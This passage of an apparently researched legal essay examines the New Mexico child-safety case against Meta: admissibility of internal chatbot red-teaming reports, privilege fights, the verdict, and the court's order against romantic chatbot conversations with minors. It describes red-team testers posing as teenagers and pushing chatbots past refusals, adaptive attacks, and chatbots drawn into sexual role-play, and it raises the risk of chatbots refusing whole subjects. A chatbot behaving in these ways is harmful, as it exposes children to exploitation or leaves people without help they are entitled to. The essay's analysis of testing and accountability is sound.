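This was probably Meta's best legal objection to the report, though it would have been much weaker if the public had used the product. It was also stronger against one document than against the whole subject of chatbots. MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026) reports that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, later denied all five of Meta's requests to restrict evidence in a trial brought by four states, finding them overbroad.

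### Fixes and tests

Rule 11-407 bars a company's opponent from proving fault by pointing to a later safety measure that would have made the earlier harm less likely. Without the rule, companies might delay repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault. New Mexico could not, for example, present Meta's January 2026 pause on teenagers' access to AI characters as an admission that the characters had been unsafe. It could mention the pause for another purpose, such as answering a claim that Meta had no practical way to keep teenagers out. The rule does not stop Meta from telling the jury about its own improvements.

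But in 1986, the federal appeals court for the region that includes New Mexico held in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* that the rule on later measures did not cover a stress test the manufacturer ran on a part after a crash. Only the steps taken because of the results were remedial. The decision does not bind New Mexico's courts, but they often look to federal rulings on similar rules. By the same reasoning, the June 2025 report was a test, and any decision Meta made not to launch was the remedial measure.

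The law protects repairs because fear of a lawsuit can discourage them, but it does not give tests the same protection. The difference is reasonable. An injured person can usually prove that a product was dangerous without mentioning that the company later changed it, but it is much harder to prove what a company knew without its staff's written records.

### Lawyers and self-criticism

A company can sometimes keep a document out of court by showing that it is privileged. New Mexico's Rule 11-503 protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal services. The underlying facts stay open to discovery, so Meta could not make a failure rate secret by emailing it to a lawyer. If its lawyers had commissioned the tests to prepare for a lawsuit, the results might have been protected, partly by a separate rule on material prepared for litigation. A test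 meant to inform a product team's launch decision would normally have no such protection, and there is no public sign that Meta claimed privilege over the June 2025 report.

Meta did claim privilege over other documents. On 9 February 2026, Biedscheid ordered the company to turn over a "highly scrutinized and previously privileged" internal document (Hughes, 2026, *Meta ordered by New Mexico to issue internal document in addiction case*). Nothing connects that document to the chatbot tests.

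Companies have also asked for a privilege that would cover self-criticism, whether or not a lawyer was involved. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* in 1970, when a federal judge in Washington refused to let a malpractice plaintiff see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed their own care. He thought doctors would stop speaking frankly if their words could be used in court.

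Most courts have since declined to extend this protection to ordinary business records. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The judges reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to look for hazards, because accidents are expensive, and rarely expect such reviews to stay confidential.

The argument is even harder to make in New Mexico than in federal court. Federal judges can develop new privileges case by case, but New Mexico's Rule 11-501 recognises only privileges that the constitution requires or that the state's Supreme Court has adopted in its rules. None of those rules includes a general privilege for self-criticism, so Biedscheid could not have created one for Meta even if he had been convinced that admitting the report would discourage testing.

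### The case against using tests in court

The best argument for a new protection for internal safety tests is that using them as evidence can put careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that does no testing has no equivalent of the June 2025 report for an opponent to find, while a competitor that hires skilled testers and records every failure has a failure rate that can be quoted in a headline. Because harder tests produce more failures, the more careful company may have the more damaging documents. Red teaming is especially exposed to this problem because much of it is voluntary and its purpose is to find faults.

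A company can lawfully protect itself by testing fewer subjects, asking testers to report aloud, leaving out percentages or putting lawyers in charge. Corporate lawyers already give some of this advice. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta in a case in Washington, D.C., describes such advice as routine. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell" and a legal manual that recommends telling managers to stop writing memos about a dispute.

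Some of this legal advice makes records more accurate. If a tester guesses why a chatbot failed, the report should label it as a guess, and a lawyer who insists on this isn't hiding anything. But engineers rely on blunt, detailed records to fix faults, and people who expect a hostile reader will write fewer of them.

The Chamber and NetChoice also argue that lawsuits put unequal pressure on the two sides. A plaintiff may have few documents to search, while a large company may have millions. The company might settle a weak case to avoid the cost of the search or to keep an embarrassing document out of the news. The argument has less force here because New Mexico took its case to a verdict, but it could matter a lot to a smaller AI company.

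However, a bad test result does the most damage to a company that ignored it or told the public something different. If Meta had shown the jury a dated decision to cancel the launch because of the June 2025 results, those results would have been evidence of care. A company that doesn't test also risks releasing a dangerous product and then facing a claim that it was negligent not to check. Disclosure is therefore likely to discourage testing most at companies that expect bad results and do not plan to act on them.

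That reply holds only if jurors and reporters hear what the company did next, and they may not. The first headline on McCoy's testimony did Meta some harm before Stone answered. Publicity could deter companies from running such tests as much as the verdict could.

### Sattizahn's account

Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, studying harm to users of Facebook Marketplace and later of the company's virtual reality headsets. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Meta tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, gave Congress internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021. He said that researchers on sensitive subjects needed an assigned lawyer to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage, and that Meta restricted the questions they could ask, softened or removed findings,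 and had recordings and notes destroyed.

Sattizahn cites a survey in which 44% of virtual reality users reported harm in the previous three weeks. He says Meta told him to present such harm as an industry-wide problem, then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky". He also says Meta demanded that he erase evidence that underage children in Germany had received sexual demands in virtual reality, and that it had outside contractors keep reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

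He was one of six current and former employees who took such complaints to Congress. They alleged that Meta's lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability", according to Serino's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*. A Meta spokesperson called the allegations "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative".

Meta also responded to specific points, and Sattizahn (2025) answered each response in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. The company said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn replied that his team had interviewed a mother with her consent and had collected nothing that identified her child. Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn didn't dispute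 the number, but said he and the other whistleblowers had done many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about.

Meta and Sattizahn disagree on the most important point, which is whether lawyers edit research results. Meta said its lawyers never do, but Sattizahn said lawyers had edited the results in almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Drafts from before and after legal review should show who is right. Sattizahn is hostile to his former employer and wants Congress to act against it, but his account doesn't rest on memory alone, because the whistleblowers gave Congress thousands of pages of documents.

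If he is right, exposure did make Meta's research less candid. But he traces the change to a leak, and a rule keeping safety tests out of court would not have prevented that leak. He worked on headsets and an online marketplace, so he is also a weak witness on how Meta red-teams its chatbots. It is unclear whether New Mexico obtained his testimony, and Biedscheid's judgment does not mention him.

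### Four documents, several courts

A separate case that the District of Columbia brought against Meta in 2023 offers better evidence that lawsuits change research. Meta had handed over four documents and then demanded them back as privileged. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled that Meta could not withhold them (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*).

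The documents are conversations among Meta researchers between November 2022 and July 2023. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. Another describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The last is about a presentation for executives on harmful content that teenagers were seeing. The large federal litigation over social media and teenagers had begun by 6 October 2022, about five weeks before the earliest conversation.

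Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability. In a footnote, she said she had not decided whether Meta had actually done so. Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

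Two courts in California then considered the same documents and reached the opposite result. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the exception did not apply. According to the brief by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, his main reason was that employees had sworn they destroyed nothing, and the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. Three days later a state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may confidentially advise on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

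In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused Meta's request to overturn Williams's orders. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The refusal to intervene early left open whether Meta had committed fraud.

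Williams read the crime-fraud exception to include misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". New Mexico's Rule 11-503 mentions only crime and fraud, so the same argument might have been harder to win in Santa Fe. The state would have had to connect the legal advice to a fraud on consumers.

The courts disagreed about whether the lawyers' advice had lost its protection. Meta didn't dispute before Williams that the messages were accurate. They are therefore good evidence that the prospect of lawsuits led Meta's lawyers to press for changes to safety research, but they do not show that Meta stopped the research.

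The June 2025 report is evidence against the stronger claim that lawsuits stop companies from testing. By then, New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta was eighteen months old and the federal litigation was in its third year, but Meta still tested a chatbot on child sexual exploitation and recorded the failures. It continued testing after McCoy showed the results to a jury, and in April 2026 it published Muse Spark's failure rate under adaptive attack. Meta has not published a comparable figure for child safety. The trial may have made it more careful about that subject, but it had not published such a figure before the trial either.

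None of this shows which tests Meta considered but decided not to run. A researcher would need testing records from several companies, covering the periods before and after each faced a major lawsuit, and the companies most affected by the problem would be the least likely to share them.

### What would otherwise stay hidden

The best argument for admitting internal tests is Biedscheid's judgment, in which he relied on them repeatedly. In June 2019 Meta tested Instagram's recommendations and found that users who followed minors' accounts would be shown similar ones. In the document reporting this test, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "Groomers", meaning adults who try to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use in a given week.

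Outsiders could not have produced these figures. A journalist can set up a few decoy accounts and describe what happens, but only Meta could see what its systems recommended to every user. Meta's public reports do not show how common the problems really are. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified in May 2026 that the reports measure how well Meta does against its own ability to detect problems.

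Court exhibits also reach people outside the case. *Written Testimony* (Lanier, 2026), submitted to the Senate, reproduced an undated Meta diagram, shown at another trial, of a feedback loop between social media use and poor mental health. Lawmakers could then question the company's own analysis instead of a critic's guess about it.

The case for disclosure is strongest when a company has made a public promise about safety. Without the internal results, a court has to compare the promise with outside tests, which the company can dismiss as artificial, as Meta did with The Wall Street Journal's. The June 2025 report is harder to judge. It contains information that nobody outside Meta could have known, but the public still cannot tell which product it describes, so it has been less useful than the research on Instagram.

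A regulator can obtain records of internal safety tests without a trial. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from seven companies about chatbots' effects on teenagers. Companies would face less publicity than in a jury trial, but parents would learn only what the commission chose to publish.

### Protecting testers

Congress adopted a compromise for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can report their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and the reports are privileged. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still use them to prove what happened. A similar law for AI could protect red-teaming reports that a company shares with a government institute or an approved outside body.

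The comparison with hospitals is flawed because a hospital keeps a chart for every patient, whereas when a chatbot fails its tests before launch, those tests may be the only record of the fault. The protection would need conditions to be fair. A company might lose it by releasing the product without fixing the problem, or by making a public claim that its own test results contradicted. New Mexico's Supreme Court could adopt such a privilege, but a federal law would be more useful to a company facing suits in dozens of states.

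Other proposals would protect outside testers. In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre called on AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. This could reduce the need for discovery, because the public would depend less on the developer's own results. It would not help a company worried that its own files could become evidence, and outsiders still could not test a product before its release.

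A more modest approach is to protect the lawyers' advice but not the research. In May 2026, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang did this with slides that Meta's lawyers had urged an employee to change. He ordered Meta to produce the original slides but let it keep its messages with the lawyers private, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Under such a rule, a company gains little by having a lawyer tone down a bad result, since its opponent will get the original anyway. The rule works only if the company keeps the original, and it doesn't help when a lawyer stops the research before it begins.

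For a red-teaming report, the equivalent would be the original results, the scenarios, the scoring rules and the record of any launch decision. Because the prompts might help someone misuse a chatbot, a judge could seal them and still let the jury see how the testers reached their figures.

The rulings in D.C. and California concerned research on social media. Axios wrote in late 2025 that lawsuits against chatbot makers were "cropping up", and tests of chatbots are likely to matter more in those cases. The chatbot will be the subject of the suit, so a judge will find it much harder to exclude the developer's own tests as irrelevant.

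## What the jury and the judge decided

Chatbots were a side issue in the Santa Fe case. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, which did not require them to decide whether its chatbots were safe. Judge Biedscheid briefly addressed chatbots in his August ruling on the nuisance claim.

### The jury's question and its answer

In Instruction 16, Biedscheid had the jurors measure the deception by deciding "how many, if any, people under 18 in New Mexico" had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. He quotes the instruction in his August judgment for the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico.

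The jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026 after one day of deliberations, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Motley Rice, a law firm that represented the state at trial, reports that the jurors held Meta liable on both of the state's claims under the Unfair Practices Act. They counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

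Biedscheid does not explain how the jurors arrived at 75,000. The number equals about 38% of the 195,453 teenagers in New Mexico who used Instagram each month in early 2024. That comparison is rough, because teenagers join and leave Instagram over the years and the jurors may have counted some of them under both claims.

Nobody can tell how much the chatbot testimony influenced the verdict, because the jurors gave numbers but no reasons. McCoy's testimony of 16 February falls within a stretch of fewer than 700 pages in a transcript that had passed page 11,300 by 12 March. The jurors also heard an assistant principal describe the sexual exploitation of students at her school, and the head of another school describe how a blackmailer had threatened his 15-year-old son on Instagram. An expert on child sexual abuse estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico had experienced abuse involving technology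 in 2023. The jurors could easily have reached the same verdict without hearing about chatbots. But they may have remembered a figure as striking as 66.8% better than its share of the transcript would suggest.

Instruction 16 limits what the June 2025 report could have contributed. If Meta never launched the tested product, that product could not have added any violations to the count. The report could still have made the jurors more willing to believe that Meta hid known dangers, or to impose the maximum penalty. Meta's released chatbots were part of the platforms whose users the jurors were counting, so evidence about those chatbots could have affected the count more directly.

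### The nuisance judgment

Biedscheid heard the second phase of the trial without a jury from 4 to 22 May and ruled on 6 August. Meta had argued that it was like a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but may not shut down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company, treating Facebook and Instagram as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The judge found that the harm was a public nuisance because it had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

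The judge also treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta had acted unreasonably. Meta was not the only cause of the harm, and he noted that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to expose someone's sexual images. But Meta was still liable because it had contributed substantially to the harm. He rejected Meta's defence under Section 230 because the state's claim was about the platforms' design.

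Torrez had asked for $3.7 billion to address the nuisance, as Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*, reported at the start of the second phase. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
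| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Administration and evaluation | $9 million |

The fund is much smaller than the state wanted, partly because Biedscheid limited the plan to five years instead of the 15 that the state's expert had proposed. He reasoned that a longer plan would pay for harms that did not yet exist. He also reduced the amount to reflect other companies' responsibility and refused to make Meta pay for entire new hospitals or clinics.

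New Mexico's public nuisance statute generally does not allow damages, so the fund is closer to paying for an environmental cleanup, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains. The fund and the jury's penalty total $942 million, the figure the New Mexico Department of Justice uses. None of the money is specifically for harm from chatbots.

Meta must also follow a set of safety rules for five years. Among other things, it must limit each teenager to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, and it cannot recommend teenagers' accounts to adults they are not connected with.

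### Four paragraphs on chatbots

Only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs concern chatbots. In paragraph 33, the judge found as fact, based only on Levine's testimony, that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to sexualised use of its chatbots.

Biedscheid's paragraph on chatbots fits awkwardly among the surrounding findings, which are about how Meta's recommendation systems bring adults into contact with children. A conversation with a chatbot need not involve a second person, and he does not explain why he treats chatbots as an extension of the same problem.

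The other three paragraphs are in the part of the judgment that sets out Meta's obligations. In paragraph 157, Biedscheid remarks on Meta's "exasperated surprise" at the misuse of its chatbots.

In paragraph 158, he finds that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He refers to users who act "maliciously or mischievously" and may harm themselves or others. The word "mischievously" extends the finding beyond adults with criminal intentions to include a bored 14-year-old who wants to see what the chatbot will say.

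The order, in paragraph 159, requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with anyone under 18.

The order forbids even non-explicit romance with a child, which Meta's content standards had allowed until 2025. It also forbids romantic chatbots with underage personas, which the company's safety staff had opposed.

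Under the order, Meta could end its pause and reopen its AI characters to teenagers in New Mexico, provided it could prevent romantic and sexual conversations.

### How strict the order is, and where it stops

By adding "prevent" to "prohibit", Biedscheid made Meta responsible for the result and not only for having a rule, and he set no acceptable number of failures. He was more lenient elsewhere in the judgment. Meta only has to make "reasonable best efforts" to develop a model that recognises users under 13, and it has five years to improve its detection of new child sexual abuse material by at least 5%.

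Under a literal reading of the chatbot order, a single romantic reply to a teenager would be a breach. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce one. If the state accuses Meta of a breach, a judge will probably have to decide how much failure is tolerable, because the order doesn't specify this.

The part about adults is also broad. A parent who asks for advice about a 16-year-old daughter's boyfriend is discussing a romantic interaction with a person under 18, and so is a survivor of abuse who describes what happened. Biedscheid presumably did not have these users in mind, but Meta could try to comply by making its chatbots refuse the whole subject, which would leave them without help.

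Meta may have grounds to appeal the chatbot order. Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms partly because doing so would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and he wrote that his decision did not seek to prohibit specific content. But the chatbot order prohibits a kind of conversation, and he considers neither law in that part of the judgment. Section 230 is the weaker objection because a chatbot's replies are not other people's posts. The outcome of a First Amendment objection is harder to predict, particularly for adults who write fiction or seek advice.

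The order's coverage also has gaps. Biedscheid applied all his abatement orders to Facebook and Instagram but excluded WhatsApp, reasoning that it does not recommend strangers or harmful content to adolescents. That makes sense for predators introduced by an algorithm but is irrelevant to a chatbot, and Meta offers its assistant in WhatsApp too. The judgment does not mention the separate Meta AI app, so it is unclear whether the order covers it.

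Biedscheid's order also sets no rules for what Meta's chatbots may tell a teenager about suicide and self-harm or about violence and hate, two of the three categories in the June 2025 report.

The protection for minors also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents". But he concluded that federal law on children's online privacy prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children, even to check their age. He therefore adopted Meta's own proposals, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Under one of them, Meta must treat a user it believes to be under 18 as a minor until the user proves otherwise. If a 15-year-old gets Meta's systems to classify him as an adult, the order still entitles him to protection, but Meta will not know that it has to provide it.

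### What the ruling means for Meta's defence of its tests

Biedscheid never mentions red teaming, so he did not rule on Meta's argument that it does not show how people experience a product. But his reasoning weakens the part of that argument about provoked failures being artificial. If Meta should expect teenagers to provoke its chatbots, a tester who poses as a 14-year-old and keeps pushing after a refusal is imitating a real kind of user.

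Biedscheid did not refute the other part of Meta's argument, that misuse of the chatbots is rare. The judge made no finding about how many people misuse them, and predictable behaviour can still be rare.

The judge's reasoning also applies better to some tests than to others. Mischievous teenagers try different wordings, lie about their age and copy tricks from their friends, but few would run an automated attack that adapts over hundreds of attempts. If the June 2025 testers behaved like determined teenagers, his view of expected misuse covers most of what they did. If they used expert methods, Meta can still say that its tests went well beyond the misuse it should expect from the public.

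The duty to prevent these conversations gives Meta a practical reason to keep running hostile tests, because it can find faults before a breach only by trying to cause them. User complaints would come only after a breach, and many teenagers would never complain.

### No testing rule and no monitor

Biedscheid could have used the June 2025 report, which was part of the first phase of the trial. He wrote that he had considered all relevant evidence from both phases. He did not explain why he left the report out, and the omission does not necessarily mean that he rejected McCoy's evidence. He may have left it out because he could legally order remedies only for harms that were already happening or were highly probable, and harm from a chatbot that Meta had decided not to launch would be neither. He may also have found Levine's testimony sufficient, or the lawyers may not have relied on the report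 in their closing submissions.

The judgment does not require Meta to test a chatbot before releasing it. The only testing Biedscheid ordered concerns Meta's system for sending CyberTips, which are reports of suspected child exploitation, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. When Meta changes that system for New Mexico, it must test whether the changes work as intended.

He also required Meta to report its current detection rate for new child sexual abuse material within 30 days and to update the figure at least once a year. The state can therefore check whether detection has improved. Meta does not have to disclose an equivalent figure for its chatbots, such as a failure rate in conversations with simulated teenagers.

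Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor. He called the state's account of what the monitor would check, and by what standard, "extremely vague". Returning to the factory analogy, he wrote that a monitor would usually measure the pollution and report whether it was within satisfactory limits. The state's monitor would also have chosen the pollutants, set the limits and decided whether the factory should make something else.

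Instead, he said, he had tried to set "objective, identifiable requirements" that the state could enforce by returning to court. Many of his orders fit that description. For example, anyone can check whether Instagram sends a teenager notifications at midnight. The chatbot order fits it much less well, because he did not define a romantic interaction or specify how to look for one, and the conversations are private. This is one of the measures for which an independent tester would have been most useful.

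Biedscheid left two ways to fill the gap. The New Mexico Department of Justice may delegate its review of Meta's compliance to any agency or outside body, which could include a team able to test chatbots. If one requirement keeps causing disputes, he may also appoint a monitor or a special master (a person who handles a defined task for the court) to deal with it.

### Appeal, bond and compliance

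Meta said it would also appeal the August ruling. News From The States reported that Torrez expected the process to take "months, if not years" and planned to press for payment in the meantime. In mid-August Meta's lawyers asked Biedscheid to let the company post a $1.8 billion bond, nearly twice the $942 million total, to stop the state from collecting during an appeal. Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs* reported that Meta had not filed the appeal by 26 August. The usual 30-day limit would have expired in early September.

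As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Meta appealed in time, whether Biedscheid approved the bond, and whether any court has suspended the chatbot order.

Biedscheid started the five-year term on 6 August but ruled that it would pause during an appeal if Meta paid a bond. Because he defined the term as the duration of Meta's obligations, they would probably pause too. Teenagers in New Mexico would then have to rely on Meta's voluntary measures until the appeal ended, although they would still get the full five years afterwards if the state won.

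Even without an appeal, the order would be hard to enforce quickly. PBS News reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta had no deadline to introduce the measures, which apply only to children in the state. Biedscheid did set dates for a few tasks, but not for the chatbot order.

Meta must report on its progress with every measure by 30 June and 31 December each year and file the reports in the case. If the deadlines are in effect, the first report is due on 31 December 2026. It would have to cover the chatbot order, but Meta could meet the requirement by describing its safeguards without giving any test results.

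In late August, Meta reached a settlement with 51 other attorneys general, worth $18 billion by Fortune's count. Torrez did not join. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he said the settlement did not go as far as what New Mexico had already won, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. At a legislative hearing that week, Crystal Brantley, a Republican state senator, asked whether New Mexico would have been "better off" joining the others. Steven Perfrement, senior counsel at the state's Department of Justice, replied that some of the settlement's changes overlapped with the court's requirements, Searchlight New Mexico reported.

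### The $25 billion privacy judgment

This judgment is easy to confuse with a much larger one against Meta in New Mexico. On 21 October 2026, in a separate lawsuit also brought by the state's attorney general, a judge ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

The privacy case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In September, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that the judge later described Meta's false assurances about privacy as "systematically broadcast".

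Meta had listed the case in a regulatory filing that spring, giving a trial date of 8 September and warning that the state might seek up to $62.85 billion. By then the Santa Fe jury had returned its $375 million verdict on child safety. The $25 billion is not a penalty for the conduct McCoy described and does not change the $942 million total in the child-safety case.

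## Whether the law should require child-safety tests before release

If Stone's account is right, Meta chose to test the product and then chose not to launch it, so no teenager used it. No American law in June 2025 appears to have required Meta to run the tests or to withhold a product that failed them. The public learned of the results only because New Mexico sued.

Legislators have since written many laws about chatbots and minors. Most set rules for how chatbots must behave, but far fewer require companies to test before release whether their chatbots follow those rules.

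### The case for leaving the tests to companies

A developer knows its own product better than a legislature does and can revise its tests whenever the product changes. A test written into law would quickly become outdated, and if the scenarios were public, developers could train their chatbots to pass them without making other conversations safer. Companies also have their own reasons to look for faults, since a scandal over children can drive away users and attract prosecutors. By Meta's account, the June 2025 report is an example of self-testing working.

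In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against heavier rules. Ambrose urges policymakers to avoid "moral panic" and favours parental controls, industry standards and "targeted safeguards that address documented harms". State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose expects the resulting patchwork to complicate matters for companies while doing little to protect children. But Ambrose also counts transparency among the best approaches, and a duty to publish test results would fit that advice better than the bans and age checks Ambrose opposes.

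Civil liberties groups have a different concern. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a bill in Congress over who decides how a child may use a chatbot. This objection mostly does not apply to compulsory testing, because parents would still decide, and could do so with more information.

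In early December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That worry is realistic for a country that imports most of its chatbots, but it has less force in California, where Meta, Google and OpenAI have their headquarters.

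### The case for compulsion

Supporters of mandatory rules argue mainly from distrust of technology companies. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. He thought social media had already shown that these companies would not regulate themselves.

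Meta's records support his argument better than the slogan does. Until August 2025 the company's content standards allowed romantic conversations with children, so a chatbot could have passed every test written to those standards and still flirted with a 13-year-old. Meta has published no failure rate that would stop a launch. And if The Wall Street Journal was right that Zuckerberg complained about a chatbot being too cautious, a product team that is more cautious than its rivals can expect objections from senior executives. A law could ease that pressure by making every competitor meet the same requirement.

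A testing law would achieve little if it let each company test against its own policy. The law would need its own definition of an unacceptable reply to a minor, and legislators would have to answer the objection that the government was deciding what a chatbot may say.

Companies and campaigners are not always on opposite sides of this debate. In early 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have required independent audits of AI companies' compliance with child-safety rules and sent the reports to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that a coalition including child-safety advocates criticised both the measure and the way its sponsors proposed it, preferring the ordinary legislative process. The sponsors paused the effort, and two bills in the legislature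 took up its framework.

Companies can also support a law while narrowing it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their main products. The definition of a "companion chatbot" could determine whether a testing law covers a general assistant such as Meta AI, which many teenagers use and outside testers drew into sexual role-play, and could also have determined whether the law covered the unreleased chatbot.

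### What the rules demand in December 2026

The main American measures and Britain's new law differ in what they ask of a company.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require safety tests before release? | What would the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Law since October 2025 | No | Crisis protocols |
| California SB 1119 | Passed the Assembly in August 2026; probably signed in September | It requires a risk assessment with the results of any evaluations | A child safety policy |
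| Federal GUARD Act | Cleared a Senate committee in April 2026 | No | Notices that the chatbot is not human |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | No | Whatever the commission publishes |
| Britain's testing defence | Power in force since June 2026 | No, but it can make tests lawful | Nothing specified |

None of these measures existed in June 2025, so judging whether one would have brought that month's report to light means assuming the measure was in force that summer.

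**California's 2025 law.** Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It mainly regulates conduct. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them.

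Operators must also publish the protocol and send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of times they referred users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The reports begin in July 2027 and will add some information about real use, which is now scarce, but the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. A chatbot that fails to recognise a crisis makes no referral, so a low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the chatbot missed many who were.

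James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and said legislators had watered it down under industry pressure, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. His organisation had sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* also describes the vetoed bill's limits on chatbots as more substantial than the law's.

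SB 243 would not have required Meta to disclose the June 2025 report. It does not cover internal tests, and an unreleased product has no users and therefore no crisis referrals to report.

California's 2026 bill *SB 1119* comes closest to compulsory testing. From 1 July 2027, the June version would require operators to carry out and document a comprehensive risk assessment before offering a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in the state. The assessment would have to cover minors' use of the chatbot and summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm that the bill lists.

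The word "any" leaves a gap. A company that had tested for sexual conversations with children would have to summarise the results, but one that had run no such test might argue that it had nothing to summarise. If a court agreed, the bill would require disclosure of tests without requiring companies to run them. The general duty to assess risk might close the gap, since an assessment of a chatbot that nobody has tried out would be hard to call comprehensive.

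Independent auditors would then check the operator's work. The text of *SB 1119* defines a child safety audit as a review of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed to comply. An auditor could do that by reading a company's records and interviewing its staff, without sending the chatbot any messages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* adds that the audits would be annual, that the attorney general would have to report, and that public prosecutors and children harmed by violations could sue.

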